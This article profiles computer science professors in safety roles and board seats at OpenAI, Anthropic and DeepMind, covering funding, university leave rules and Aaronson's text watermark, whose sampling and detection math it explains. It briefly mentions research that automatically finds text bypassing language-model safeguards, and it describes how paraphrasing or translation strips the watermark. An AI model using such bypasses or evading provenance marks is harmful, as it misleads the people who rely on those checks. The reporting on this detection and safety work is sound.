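# Machine learning professors in safety jobs and board seats at frontier AI companies

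## Who the professors are and how academic AI safety was funded before

Since 2022, several senior computer science professors have taken AI safety jobs at the companies that build the most capable AI models, or joined the boards that oversee them. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. A large part of it is alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Until about 2023, university researchers who wanted to work on alignment often sought money from philanthropists, many of whom had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers. The company posts offered another way to pay for the work and gave professors access to models that no university could afford to train.

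Frontier AI companies, known in the field as frontier labs, train the most capable general AI models, which can write code, answer medical questions and draft contracts without separate training for each task. The relevant ones here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training such a model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and the lab normally keeps the model on its own servers. Outsiders can pay to send it questions, but they can't inspect its internal workings or search its training text unless the lab lets them.

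### The professors

The four best-known cases differ in how much of the professor's time the company gets, and in whether it employs the professor at all.

| Professor | University post | Company role | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Aaronson | University of Texas at Austin, professor of computer science | OpenAI, researcher on the theoretical foundations of AI safety | June 2022 | 2024 |
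| Boaz Barak | Harvard, Catalyst Professor of Computer Science | OpenAI, member of technical staff, alignment and safety | 2024 | Continuing |
| Roger Grosse | University of Toronto, associate professor of computer science | Anthropic, member of technical staff, Alignment Science team | By 2023 | Continuing |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University, professor, and head of the Machine Learning Department when he joined the board | OpenAI, board director and chair of the Safety and Security Committee | August 2024 | Continuing |

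("Member of technical staff" is the usual title for a researcher or engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic, junior or senior.)

Aaronson and Barak came from theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and can't do efficiently. Barak wrote a widely used textbook on computational complexity with Sanjeev Arora, and his own biography still lists theoretical computer science among his interests, alongside AI safety. Aaronson had spent most of his career on quantum computing. It wasn't obvious what either of them would do at a company that trains neural networks. In *OpenAI!*, the blog post that announced his move, Aaronson admitted that he didn't know yet, and he told one commenter that he wouldn't be writing machine learning code.

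Aaronson did have some candidate problems. One was how a learner can gather enough data when a single wrong query might be fatal. Another was what it means to explain why a neural network produced a given output, and how hard such an explanation is to compute. The idea closest to his old field was to have weak agents check strong ones. For many problems, such as Sudoku, checking an answer looks far easier than finding it. If the same were true of AI systems' work, people or weaker models could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Aaronson noted that machine learning does show a gap of this kind, since a program can tell a good picture of a cat from a bad one more easily than it can draw one. But he said the gap is usually much smaller than the exponential one that theorists conjecture for the hardest puzzles.

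Grosse's and Kolter's earlier research was closer to safety. Grosse describes his as trying to understand how neural networks behave during training and to make training faster and more reliable. He now applies that understanding to alignment. Kolter specializes in robustness, which means getting a model to behave correctly even when someone tampers with its input. OpenAI (2024) credited him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. In 2023 his team showed how to search automatically for text that bypasses a language model's safeguards.

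Aleksander Madry of MIT joined OpenAI in 2023 and set up its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks before release. In July 2024 the company moved him to a different research role, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*. He resigned in May 2026. Five months later La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that he was returning to OpenAI to work with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

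David Duvenaud, Grosse's colleague at Toronto, was also working at Anthropic when the two received five-year chairs at the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute. The University of Toronto announced the appointments in *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. Duvenaud has since returned to Toronto. Sam Bowman of New York University went to Anthropic on sabbatical in 2022 and stayed to lead alignment research. Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind around the start of 2024. Bowman and Dragan still held those roles in 2025.

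### Employees and directors

Kolter's position is unlike the others because he doesn't work for OpenAI's management. The company pays its staff researchers, chooses their managers, decides which projects get computing power, and can change or end their jobs. It made an ordinary change of this kind in 2024, when it moved Madry to a new post and gave someone else much of the management of the team he had founded. The new post was reportedly a bigger role in research, so the move needn't have been a demotion. Employees also see confidential work and agree not to disclose it. Aaronson signed a nondisclosure agreement and told his readers to expect his general thoughts on AI safety but no company secrets.

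A director at OpenAI sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. Directors review what the company's staff give them, ask for more, and approve or refuse, but they don't run experiments. Kolter chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt the release of a model. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) still described him as the committee's leader in September.

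That story was about a new member of the same committee, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. His statement on joining suggests what a director can say that an employee might not. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board did not mean he endorsed the company's safety practices. The OpenAI Foundation welcomed him as someone prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

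A board's legal powers can exceed its practical ones. In November 2023 an earlier OpenAI board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it had every right to do. It took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

### Who paid for academic safety research before 2023

Effective altruism took shape around 2010. Its adherents compare causes by how much good an extra dollar or year of work would do. Some of them shifted their focus from malaria nets to risks that could kill everyone, because even a small cut in the chance of human extinction looks very valuable if one counts all the people who might live later. They also favour neglected problems, since the tenth researcher on a topic probably adds more than the ten-thousandth. Alignment appealed to them for both reasons, as it was meant to reduce extinction risk and very few academics worked on it in 2015.

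The largest EA-linked funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had a small part in the first sizeable grant round for academic AI safety, in 2015, when the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million, most of it from Elon Musk, to 37 projects. In 2016 Coefficient Giving gave Berkeley about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. The next year it gave $2.4 million to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal and about $1.3 million for Percy Liang's research at Stanford. In 2018 it began a fellowship for doctoral students.

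These sums are modest by the standards of computer science. Spread over five years, the Berkeley grant came to about $1.1 million a year, enough for a small group of students and postdoctoral researchers. It mattered because other funding was harder to get. Government agencies usually ask panels of academics to judge proposals, and most academics at the time thought of alignment as speculative, if they thought of it at all. Aaronson had known since about 2005 about the people who worried over AI risk, but he kept his distance because he could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded for decades against the scientific mainstream. He later conceded that he had waited for systems such as GPT-3, which he could point to if anyone questioned whether the subject was real. A doctoral student with a career to make had more cause for caution than a tenured professor, and a grant from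 someone who already believed in the topic removed part of the risk.

Funders outside effective altruism (EA) also paid for academic work. The US military's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2017 and another on defending models against deceptive inputs in 2019. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of academic computer science, ran a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with Amazon. Canada's government set up the CIFAR AI Chairs, which both Grosse and Duvenaud have held. Two Canadian business leaders, Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman, made the Schwartz Reisman Institute possible with a gift in 2019. Many theorists relied on general fellowships that had nothing to do with safety.

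So how much EA money mattered depends on what one counts as AI safety. Robustness, fairness and explanation were respectable topics that agencies funded through their programmes. Researchers studying how to control a future system smarter than its makers had far fewer places to apply for funding. The distinction became less clear in 2023, when the NSF opened a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, with Coefficient Giving as a partner.

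EA funding was vulnerable too, because so much of it came from a few people. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and quickly became the second big EA source of money for AI safety. His exchange went bankrupt in November. Researchers who had counted on the fund's money had to look elsewhere, and many turned to Coefficient Giving.

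The labs also had some ties to these funders. Coefficient Giving granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, and Coefficient Giving's director at the time joined OpenAI's board. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Bankman-Fried led the next one. A professor who moved from a grant to a company salary around 2022 could therefore end up at a firm that EA-linked money had helped to build.

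No grant could pay for training a frontier model. Altman put the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at more than $100 million, roughly eighteen times the founding grant of the Berkeley center.

### What dependence means

Whether the company jobs made these academics more independent can't be settled by counting funders. Dependence, in the sense used here, means needing something that another party can withhold and that is hard to get elsewhere. The idea comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who set it out in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). In Emerson's account, A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about the goals that B can help or hinder, and falls with how easily A can reach those goals some other way. He then defined power by the same quantity:

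power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B can have power in this sense without ever using it, and an observer may never see it used. A professor's dependence on a lab therefore does not prove that the lab has distorted the professor's research.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik extended the idea to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that dependence is determined by how important a resource is, how much discretion the other party has over who gets it and how they use it, and how few alternatives there are. They treated importance and concentration of control as multiplying each other, so dependence stays low if a vital resource has a hundred suppliers or if the only supplier sells something nobody needs. They also distinguished the size of a resource from how critical it is, since an office spends little of its budget on electricity but can't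 work without it.

Some safety research requires access to a company's models or data, which a grant alone doesn't provide. For example, one question on Grosse's research list is which training examples were responsible when an AI system does something surprising. To answer that about Anthropic's models, a researcher needs Anthropic's training data. Models that anyone can download are a partial substitute, but their developers seldom publish all the training text.

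Labs may in turn need professors for their expertise or their reputation. Aaronson himself asked whether OpenAI had hired him just so it could say he was working on the problem, and wrote, "I can't prove that you shouldn't worry about that."

Applied to a professor with a company post, all this comes down to four questions.

1. **Who pays the salary?** Tenure changes the answer a good deal. Someone who can return to a full-time university job loses income by leaving a lab, but not a livelihood.
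2. **Who supplies research money, computing power and model access?** These need separate answers, because a researcher can often replace one grant with another and may have no replacement for a particular model.
3. **Where do the ideas and colleagues come from?** Aaronson took no EA grant to go to OpenAI, yet readers of his blog first pressed him to work on alignment, Jan Leike of OpenAI recruited him after seeing the exchange, and the theory he hoped to build on owed much to Christiano, his own former undergraduate student at MIT. A change of employer leaves debts of that kind where they were.
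4. **Who can end the arrangement?** A lab can dismiss an employee or withdraw access, a university can refuse to extend a leave, and the professor can quit. It matters which of them would lose most by it.

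## How a professor holds a company job: leave, part-time posts and dual appointments

Full-time professors may work for companies on the side, but usually for no more than about a day a week. The Harvard Graduate School of Design's *GSD Faculty Leave Policies* (2021) cap outside activities at 20% of a full-time professor's effort during the academic year, in line with a university-wide statement. MIT also lets its faculty spend up to 20% of their working time on outside professional activities, and doesn't make them report the hours. Consulting for a lab fits inside that allowance, and a board seat such as Kolter's plausibly could, but a research job doesn't. Aaronson, for example, planned to keep 30% of his time for his university while he worked for OpenAI, which left about three and a half days a week for the company.

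A professor who wants to hold a company job needs the university to agree to a special arrangement. Aaronson and Madry took leave. Grosse and Duvenaud held posts at Toronto while they worked at Anthropic. Barak has a part-time professorship that Harvard designed for people who also work in industry.

### Permission, pay and ownership

A lab can recruit informally. After the exchange on his blog, Aaronson talked at length with Leike and others, and he announced the move only the week before he started. Universities have more procedure, mostly because someone has to teach the courses. At Harvard, a professor applies to the department chair, who can delay a leave that would hurt the department's teaching, and the request then goes to an associate dean. *Chapter 3A*, the leave rules of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, also covers the engineering school where Barak works. It set a deadline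 of December 1, 2025 for leave in the academic year that began the following autumn. Aaronson shared the concern about teaching. When a reader asked whether he would still teach his quantum information course, he apologised and said the students counting on it had given him more pause than anything else.

Harvard grants leave for at most a year at a time. A professor can occasionally get a second unpaid year for public service, but after two consecutive years must return or resign. Harvard Medical School's *17.1. Leaves of Absence* traces the limit to a policy that the university's governing board reaffirmed in 1975. It applies the limit to tenured and untenured faculty alike, and ends the appointment of a professor who hasn't returned after two years. MIT's *7.5 Leaves of Absence and Faculty Teaching Relief* is a little more flexible. It allows one academic year of unpaid professional leave,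 which the dean can extend to two, and the Provost can approve a longer leave in extraordinary circumstances. Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) also treats two consecutive years as the normal maximum.

During unpaid leave, the company pays the professor. The main alternative is a sabbatical, and MIT offers tenured professors either half a year at full salary or a full year at half salary after six years of service. But a university may still limit outside work while it is paying the professor. Harvard FAS's *Chapter 3E* applies the 20% rule to tenure-track professors during paid leave but not unpaid leave.

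Harvard University's *Guidelines for Managing Faculty Research Portfolio During Leave of Absence* (2024) treat a year or more of full-time company work as a break from research at Harvard. A professor on this kind of unpaid leave can't conduct research at the university, so another professor has to take over the grants, with the funding agency's approval. The guidelines also strongly recommend that the professor stop mentoring Harvard students and postdoctoral researchers, because a student might invent something under the professor's guidance, leaving it unclear whether the company or the university owns it. If there is a compelling reason to continue mentoring, two university offices have to agree, and the parties should settle ownership in writing.

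MIT's *Consulting as an Outside Professional Activity* says consulting work should be "separate and distinct" from a professor's research at MIT, to avoid ownership disputes and keep bias out of the research. A chemist who studies one class of compounds and advises a company about another can do this fairly easily. It is harder for an AI safety professor who consults for a frontier lab, because the lab wants help with the same problems the professor studies.

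### Leave with an end date: Aaronson and Madry

Aaronson worked for OpenAI mostly from home in Texas, with occasional trips to San Francisco. He reserved 30% of his time to run UT Austin's Quantum Information Center and work with his students and postdocs. Universities differ on whether professors on leave should keep working with their students. Harvard's guidelines discourage it, but Columbia SIPA expects professors to go on supervising their students' theses.

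Aaronson had announced a one-year leave, but it lasted two years. In his November 2023 blog post *Updates!*, he wrote that his current contract with OpenAI would expire the following summer. He told a commenter on his May 2024 post *Openness on OpenAI* that he was a temporary contractor and held no shares in the company.

Aaronson had gone to OpenAI to work with Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, who had recruited him and acted as his bosses. Both resigned that month, and OpenAI was splitting up their Superalignment team, which included Aaronson and worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. He said Leike's resignation shocked him, but he stayed because his leave was about to end anyway. He used his remaining months to push for the release of a watermark he had designed for AI-generated text.

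Aaronson then went back to Austin. World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson* describes him as holding a named chair in computer science there and as founding director of the quantum center, after two years as a "guest researcher" at OpenAI. The visit changed his academic plans. He meant to move some of his research toward problems that combine theoretical computer science and AI safety, recruit students who wanted to work on them, and apply for grants. He was open to another sabbatical or consulting arrangement with an AI organisation, but he expected to remain mainly an academic and didn't want a job that required him to speak for a company or censor himself.

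Madry was away from MIT for longer. He ran OpenAI's Preparedness team until July 2024, when the company removed him from that job. CNBC reported that he was on leave at the time from two MIT roles, as director of the Center for Deployable Machine Learning and as a leader of the AI Policy Forum.

The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* reported that the bigger research role OpenAI announced to its staff was in reasoning. A person who had seen the announcement told the outlet that the new role looked far less prominent than the old one. But Altman called Madry's new work a "very important research project" in a post quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp*, and said that two other executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, would take over Preparedness in the meantime. OpenAI told CNBC that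 Madry would still do core safety work. A group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety at the company less than a week after the move, so their letter can't have caused it.

The bleakest account appeared in April 2025 in Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter about AI and capitalism. A former senior employee said that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role at OpenAI who had any power. That is one anonymous opinion, but Altman also had good reason to make the new job sound important.

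Madry stayed for almost two more years. When he resigned in May 2026, he said he was starting a venture on the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*, which relayed a report by The Verge. If he was on leave from MIT throughout his time at OpenAI, his leave exceeded the two years a dean can approve, and the Provost would have had to find that his circumstances were extraordinary. MIT could have decided they were, given how few people had done that job. By October, La Nación was reporting that he would return to OpenAI.

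### Two jobs at once: Grosse and Duvenaud

Grosse and Duvenaud kept their professorships at the University of Toronto while working at Anthropic, and did not present the company job as a visit. The university did not appear to object, and its announcement of their chairs at the Schwartz Reisman Institute listed the Anthropic jobs among their credentials. David Lie, the institute's incoming director, expected both professors to help set its research agenda and explain its findings to the public. Duvenaud hoped the institute would host visitors and advise governments.

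The announcement didn't specify how the two would divide their weeks or which employer would pay for what. Grosse did describe a division of subject matter, saying that universities are good for fundamental and forward-looking research that "might not be directly on a company's critical path" but would help safety work at many organisations.

This is a convincing reason for a lab researcher to keep a university post, but a less convincing way to divide the work between the two jobs. Some of Grosse's fundamental questions, such as the one about training examples, concern the kind of model that Anthropic trains and the University of Toronto can't. A professor on full leave can at least put one employer's projects aside for a year, while one who holds both jobs at once has to keep deciding which ideas belong to which employer.

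Keeping a university post makes it easy to leave the company. When Duvenaud went back to Toronto, he still had a permanent post and a chair there.

### Harvard's Catalyst Professorship

In 2024 Harvard's provost created a post for senior professors who want to keep an industry job. The Harvard Gazette's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* describes it as part-time and open to all disciplines. Three people have received the post so far, and Boaz Barak is the only one who works on AI safety. The others are Michael Brenner, an applied mathematician who is also a principal scientist at Google Research, and Doug Melton, a stem-cell biologist who is also a research fellow at Vertex Pharmaceuticals.

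Melton was the first to hold the new post, and his case suggests why Harvard created it. In 2022 he gave up one of the university's most prestigious chairs to work at Vertex on a treatment for type 1 diabetes, and Harvard Magazine's *Where the Grass Is Greener* (2025) listed him among the scientists Harvard had lost. Under the ordinary rules, a professor in his position could come back full-time or stay away. The new post let him teach and do research at Harvard again without leaving Vertex.

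Barak's dates also fit the two-year limit fairly well. According to Wikipedia, he joined OpenAI's alignment team in January 2024, although Aaronson was already calling him an OpenAI colleague in November 2023. Barak's website lists no courses between spring 2023 and fall 2025, when he became a Catalyst Professor. If he was on leave from January 2024, he would have had to choose between Harvard and OpenAI by the end of 2025. This is an inference from the dates, and Harvard may have had other reasons for the timing.

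The post allows a substantial company job that continues during term, which the 20% rule would forbid. In return, the professor has to keep up "teaching commitments" and contribute to Harvard's academic mission. Harvard's announcement doesn't specify the number of courses or the division of hours, so Barak's own workload is the best guide to what the post requires. In fall 2025 he taught one graduate course, on AI safety, which met on Thursdays for two and three-quarter hours. *CS 2881R* (2025), the course page, lists four teaching fellows. Barak (2026) has been publishing students' notes from a new run of the course this fall. He also co-directs undergraduate studies in computer science in the spring, according to Harvard SEAS's *Boaz Barak*.

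He still has research students. His website lists four, along with two postdocs, though he isn't looking for new students to supervise alone. It also lists funding from the Simons Foundation's fellowship for theorists, Harvard's Kempner Institute and three US government agencies. So his university group still has its own funding while he works at OpenAI, and none of the current funders he names is an EA organisation.

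In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), Barak acknowledged that teaching AI safety while on OpenAI's alignment team was obviously a potential conflict of interest. He had booked guest lecturers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent research groups, but he found OpenAI speakers easier to get and knew OpenAI's methods best. One class discussed the model spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and students wrote specs of their own. Barak found the discussion fascinating and said that some of it might inform his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's spec. This is probably good for the model spec, but such exchanges between a classroom and a company also make university lawyers want an agreement about who owns the ideas.

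### What tenure protects

Tenure protects a professor's university job from the company. OpenAI could move Madry off Preparedness, but it had no control over his professorship at MIT. A professor who falls out with a lab can return to the university and choose their own research topics, which most of the lab's employees can't do.

A university post protects a professor on full leave less as time passes. The grants may have gone to a colleague and the students to other advisers, and Harvard holds the job for only two years. A professor who relies on the post for the security to disagree with a company is better off doing so in the first year of leave than in the third. This matters less for Barak and Grosse, because neither is on a leave that is about to run out, but their university posts still don't replace everything the companies provide.

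People lose access to a lab's internal models when their job there ends. They also lose any unvested shares, which employees receive only if they stay until a set date. Aaronson had none, but a regular employee may have a lot to lose.

Tenure can't preserve a professor's team inside a company either. Aaronson's team was breaking up before his contract ended, and Preparedness went through a similar change after Madry lost his role leading it. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, and by April 2025 Candela had stepped down to become, in his own description, an intern on a healthcare project. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, so Madry's old job no longer existed in the same form.

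Tenured professors have a secure job to return to, but the exits so far don't show that they are more likely than other staff to leave when they think a lab is being careless. Aaronson left on schedule, Madry left for a new venture long after his reassignment, and Duvenaud went back to a post he had never given up. The sharpest public departures of 2024 came from full-time company staff. Leike said as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for very capable AI, resigned partly over limits on what he could publish. There are too few cases to conclude that tenure makes no difference. But experienced safety researchers were in demand, and those without tenure could move to another lab, as John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, did when he left for Anthropic in August 2024.

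## Scott Aaronson's text watermark at OpenAI

Aaronson spent the summer of 2022 looking for something a complexity theorist could do about AI safety. He settled on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in generated text so that a detector can recognise its source. The idea came partly from trolls on his blog, who were impersonating other people convincingly. He realised that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, would make this much easier. Nearly every misuse he could think of, from cheating on term papers to mass propaganda, required someone to hide that a machine had written the text, and a watermark would make that harder.

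OpenAI had simpler options than watermarking. It could store everything its models wrote and look up suspect passages, but the results might reveal what other customers used the models for. It could also train a classifier to tell human prose from machine prose. In early 2023 Aaronson told Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, that such classifiers did better than chance but had flagged parts of the Bible and the Declaration of Independence. He also expected any given classifier to get worse as the models improved, since the purpose of a language model is to predict what a person would write.

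### Choosing the next token

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT's vocabulary had about 100,000 of them. At each step the neural network gives every token i a probability p_i of coming next, and OpenAI's server draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The ball rolls down the", the word "hill" might have a 99% probability, but in other places several tokens are about equally likely.

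Aaronson left the probabilities alone and replaced the random draw. Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, described a secret key that only OpenAI would know. The key generates a number r_i between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can compute them again later. The model then picks the token with the largest value of

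r_i^(1/p_i)

Suppose the text so far is "The train was", and the model gives "late" a probability of 0.7 and "full" a probability of 0.3. The key generates 0.5 for "late" and 0.2 for "full".

- "late": 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37
- "full": 0.2^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.005

So the model writes "late". An unlikely token is chosen only if its r is close to 1, because raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. Here "full" would have needed an r above about 0.74.

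This rule keeps the original probabilities. If each r is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the chance that r_i^(1/p_i) is below x is the chance that r_i is below x^(p_i), which is x^(p_i). For the rule to pick token i with a value close to x, token i's value must land there, which has probability density p_i · x^(p_i − 1). Every other token's value must also be below x, which has probability x^(1 − p_i), because the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_i. The powers of x cancel when these two are multiplied, leaving p_i. Adding this up over all x from 0 to 1 gives p_i, so the rule still picks "late" 70% of the time.

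Aaronson said some people were surprised when he explained this, because they expected a stronger watermark to make the writing worse. Simpler schemes do have that problem, because they raise the probabilities of certain tokens.

In the prototype, each r depended on the candidate token and the four before it. If r depended only on the candidate, the model would always favour the same words, and users might notice. If it depended on fifty tokens, changing one word would erase the signal in all the fifty-token windows that contained it.

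The scheme reduces variety in the model's output. The key and the preceding text determine each token, so a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer. Aaronson's remedy was to mix in some true randomness, which weakens the watermark's signal.

### Finding the signal

The detector needs the text and the key. It doesn't need the user's prompt or the model's probabilities, which is lucky, because a teacher holding an essay has neither. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up

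ln(1/(1 − r))

If a person wrote the text, the r values are unrelated to the choice of words, so they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of ln(1/(1 − r)) over that range is 1, and a 200-token text therefore scores about 200.

The average is higher for watermarked text because the model chose tokens with high r. A token with probability 1 still scores 1 on average, since it would have been chosen whatever its r was. A token with probability 1/2 averages 1.5, and one with probability 1/10 averages about 2.9. Across many steps like the one with the train, the average is about 1.45.

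A single token can't show whether a text is watermarked. "Late" won with an r of 0.5, which scores only 0.69, less than the average for human writing. Longer passages give stronger evidence because the gap between the watermarked and human totals grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random variation grows only with its square root. If every choice in a 200-token passage were a coin flip between two tokens, the watermarked total would be about 300, while the human total would average 200 with a standard deviation of about 14.

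Most text is more predictable than that. The relevant measure is entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token, which is zero when the model is certain. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows like

(1/entropy²) × log(1/error rate)

Halving the average entropy per token quadruples the length of text needed to detect the watermark, while reducing the error rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000 only doubles it. In practice, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

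Very predictable text, such as a list of the first 200 prime numbers, is hard for anyone to watermark because the model has almost no choices in which to hide a signal. The watermark survives light editing, since changing one token affects only the five windows that contain it. Replacing a random tenth of the tokens leaves about 59% of the windows intact, and replacing a quarter leaves about 24%. Translation or a rewrite by another AI model removes nearly all of them, and Aaronson said he didn't know how to defend against either.

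If OpenAI published the key, anyone could check a text for the watermark, but a cheat could also keep editing until the detector found nothing, and an enemy of the company could put its watermark on something vile. If OpenAI keeps the key secret, everyone else has to trust its answers. Filan gave the example of police asking whether ChatGPT had helped a terrorist, when OpenAI would have an interest in the answer being no. Aaronson wanted a scheme in which anyone could check for the watermark but only the company could insert it, though he didn't know how to build one.

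### Why OpenAI didn't release it

By the time of the lecture, OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype. Aaronson hoped the company would include it in future GPT releases.

ChatGPT came out within weeks, and teachers ran into the problem Aaronson had been working on. But in early 2023 he told Filan that OpenAI was still weighing the pros and cons. That summer the White House obtained voluntary commitments from OpenAI, Google and other companies to develop ways of telling users when content was AI-generated. The Columbia Journalism Review later mentioned this promise alongside OpenAI's unreleased tool. In May 2024 Aaronson wrote of "a long delay", but he was pleased that interest had recently grown at OpenAI, at other companies and among legislators.

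In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had been arguing about the watermark for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about one. OODA Loop's *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* reproduces a quotation from a person familiar with the matter: "It's just a matter of pressing a button." Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* reports that, according to internal documents, the tool was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text.

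The Journal also obtained the results of two surveys from April 2023, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. In the first, which OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed believed technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* overstated the last result, reporting that 30% would probably switch to a rival.

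OpenAI gave its own reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), published the same day as Willison's post. It called the method highly accurate, even against local changes such as paraphrasing, but said a determined person could trivially get around it by rewriting the whole text with other tools. It worried that the method could stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. It also said that a low error rate still produces many errors at scale. If a detector wrongly flagged one human essay in 1,000, universities that checked ten million human essays would accuse 10,000 honest students. The company had put images, audio and video first because it thought they were riskier than text.

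These concerns are reasonable, but not all of them favour withholding the tool. How much circumvention matters depends on who is doing it. A government running a propaganda campaign can easily afford a second model to get around the watermark, but students may not make the effort. Aaronson told Axios in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) that most academic cheaters are "pretty low effort, otherwise they'd do the work." The concern about non-native speakers is about how teachers treat a correct result. A classifier may mistake these writers' plain English for a machine's, but the watermark would flag them because they had used ChatGPT. A university could allow them to use it.

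The objection about competition was harder to answer. Willison argued that once several companies sold good models, a watermark on one would drive away customers without stopping cheats, who could use another. After leaving OpenAI, Aaronson similarly told Axios that every company was wary of going first. This is still a commercial reason for withholding a safety measure, and the Journal described employees as torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users. But the watermark wouldn't have helped teachers much if students had switched to a rival model without one.

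Aaronson had little influence over whether OpenAI released the watermark. The company had paid his salary, found him an engineer and given him weekly calls with Sutskever, who told him to keep working on the watermark but was more interested in the mathematical definition of goodness. Tenure in Austin made it safer for Aaronson to argue with the company, but he had no vote on the release. OpenAI held the key, the servers and the survey results, and it made the decision.

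Aaronson didn't need OpenAI for the mathematics. The scheme doesn't use the internals of the neural network, so he could have worked it out at his university, and other researchers came up with some of the same ideas while he was still writing his paper. He needed OpenAI to use the scheme, because a watermark has no effect until the company running the model turns it on. In Emerson's sense, he depended very little on the company for his theorem and almost completely for its use in ChatGPT. The idea didn't stay inside OpenAI, because he explained it to a public audience five months into the job.

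### Text watermarks in 2026

OpenAI finally released a text watermark because of European law. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to make its output, including text, detectable by machines. Companies that follow a voluntary code of practice on how to do this are presumed to comply with the Act, but they may choose another method, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The first draft of the code stated that no single technique was good enough and recommended several layers of marking, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025).

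California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, is narrower and doesn't cover text. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer the public a free detector.

OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on October 5, 2026, five months after the end of the delay that the student at Aaronson's lecture had requested. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), the company presented the watermark as a response to the Act and warned that the technology was early and had significant limitations. Over the following weeks, OpenAI would begin applying it to eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in the EU. Businesses outside the EU that build on OpenAI's models could choose to turn it on, according to *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026).

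The new method, textGrain, isn't Aaronson's. *TextSeal2* (2026), a paper on a competing watermark, lists nine authors for textGrain's technical report in its references, and he isn't one of them. But academics were involved again. The first author, Xiang Li, is a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. In an interview with China Science Daily, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (Fan Xiaoli, 2026), Li explained the method with a sentence about the weather in which the model gives "warm" and "cold" equal probability. Half the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%. Under Aaronson's rule, any particular key would fully determine the word. textGrain leaves some of the choice to chance, and its designers set a limit on how much randomness the watermark may use up. This gives users more varied answers but makes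 the watermark somewhat harder to detect.

textGrain's detection rates are modest. At a target of one false alarm per 100 texts, it catches about 95% of 400-token passages on psychology and about 80% of 200-token ones. Replacing 10% of the words in a 400-token text with synonyms cuts detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cuts it to 17%. Detection is even harder in mathematics because there are so few ways to write a formula. The Journal's 99.9% figure is far higher, but it applied to texts that were long enough, and nobody has said how long they had to be.

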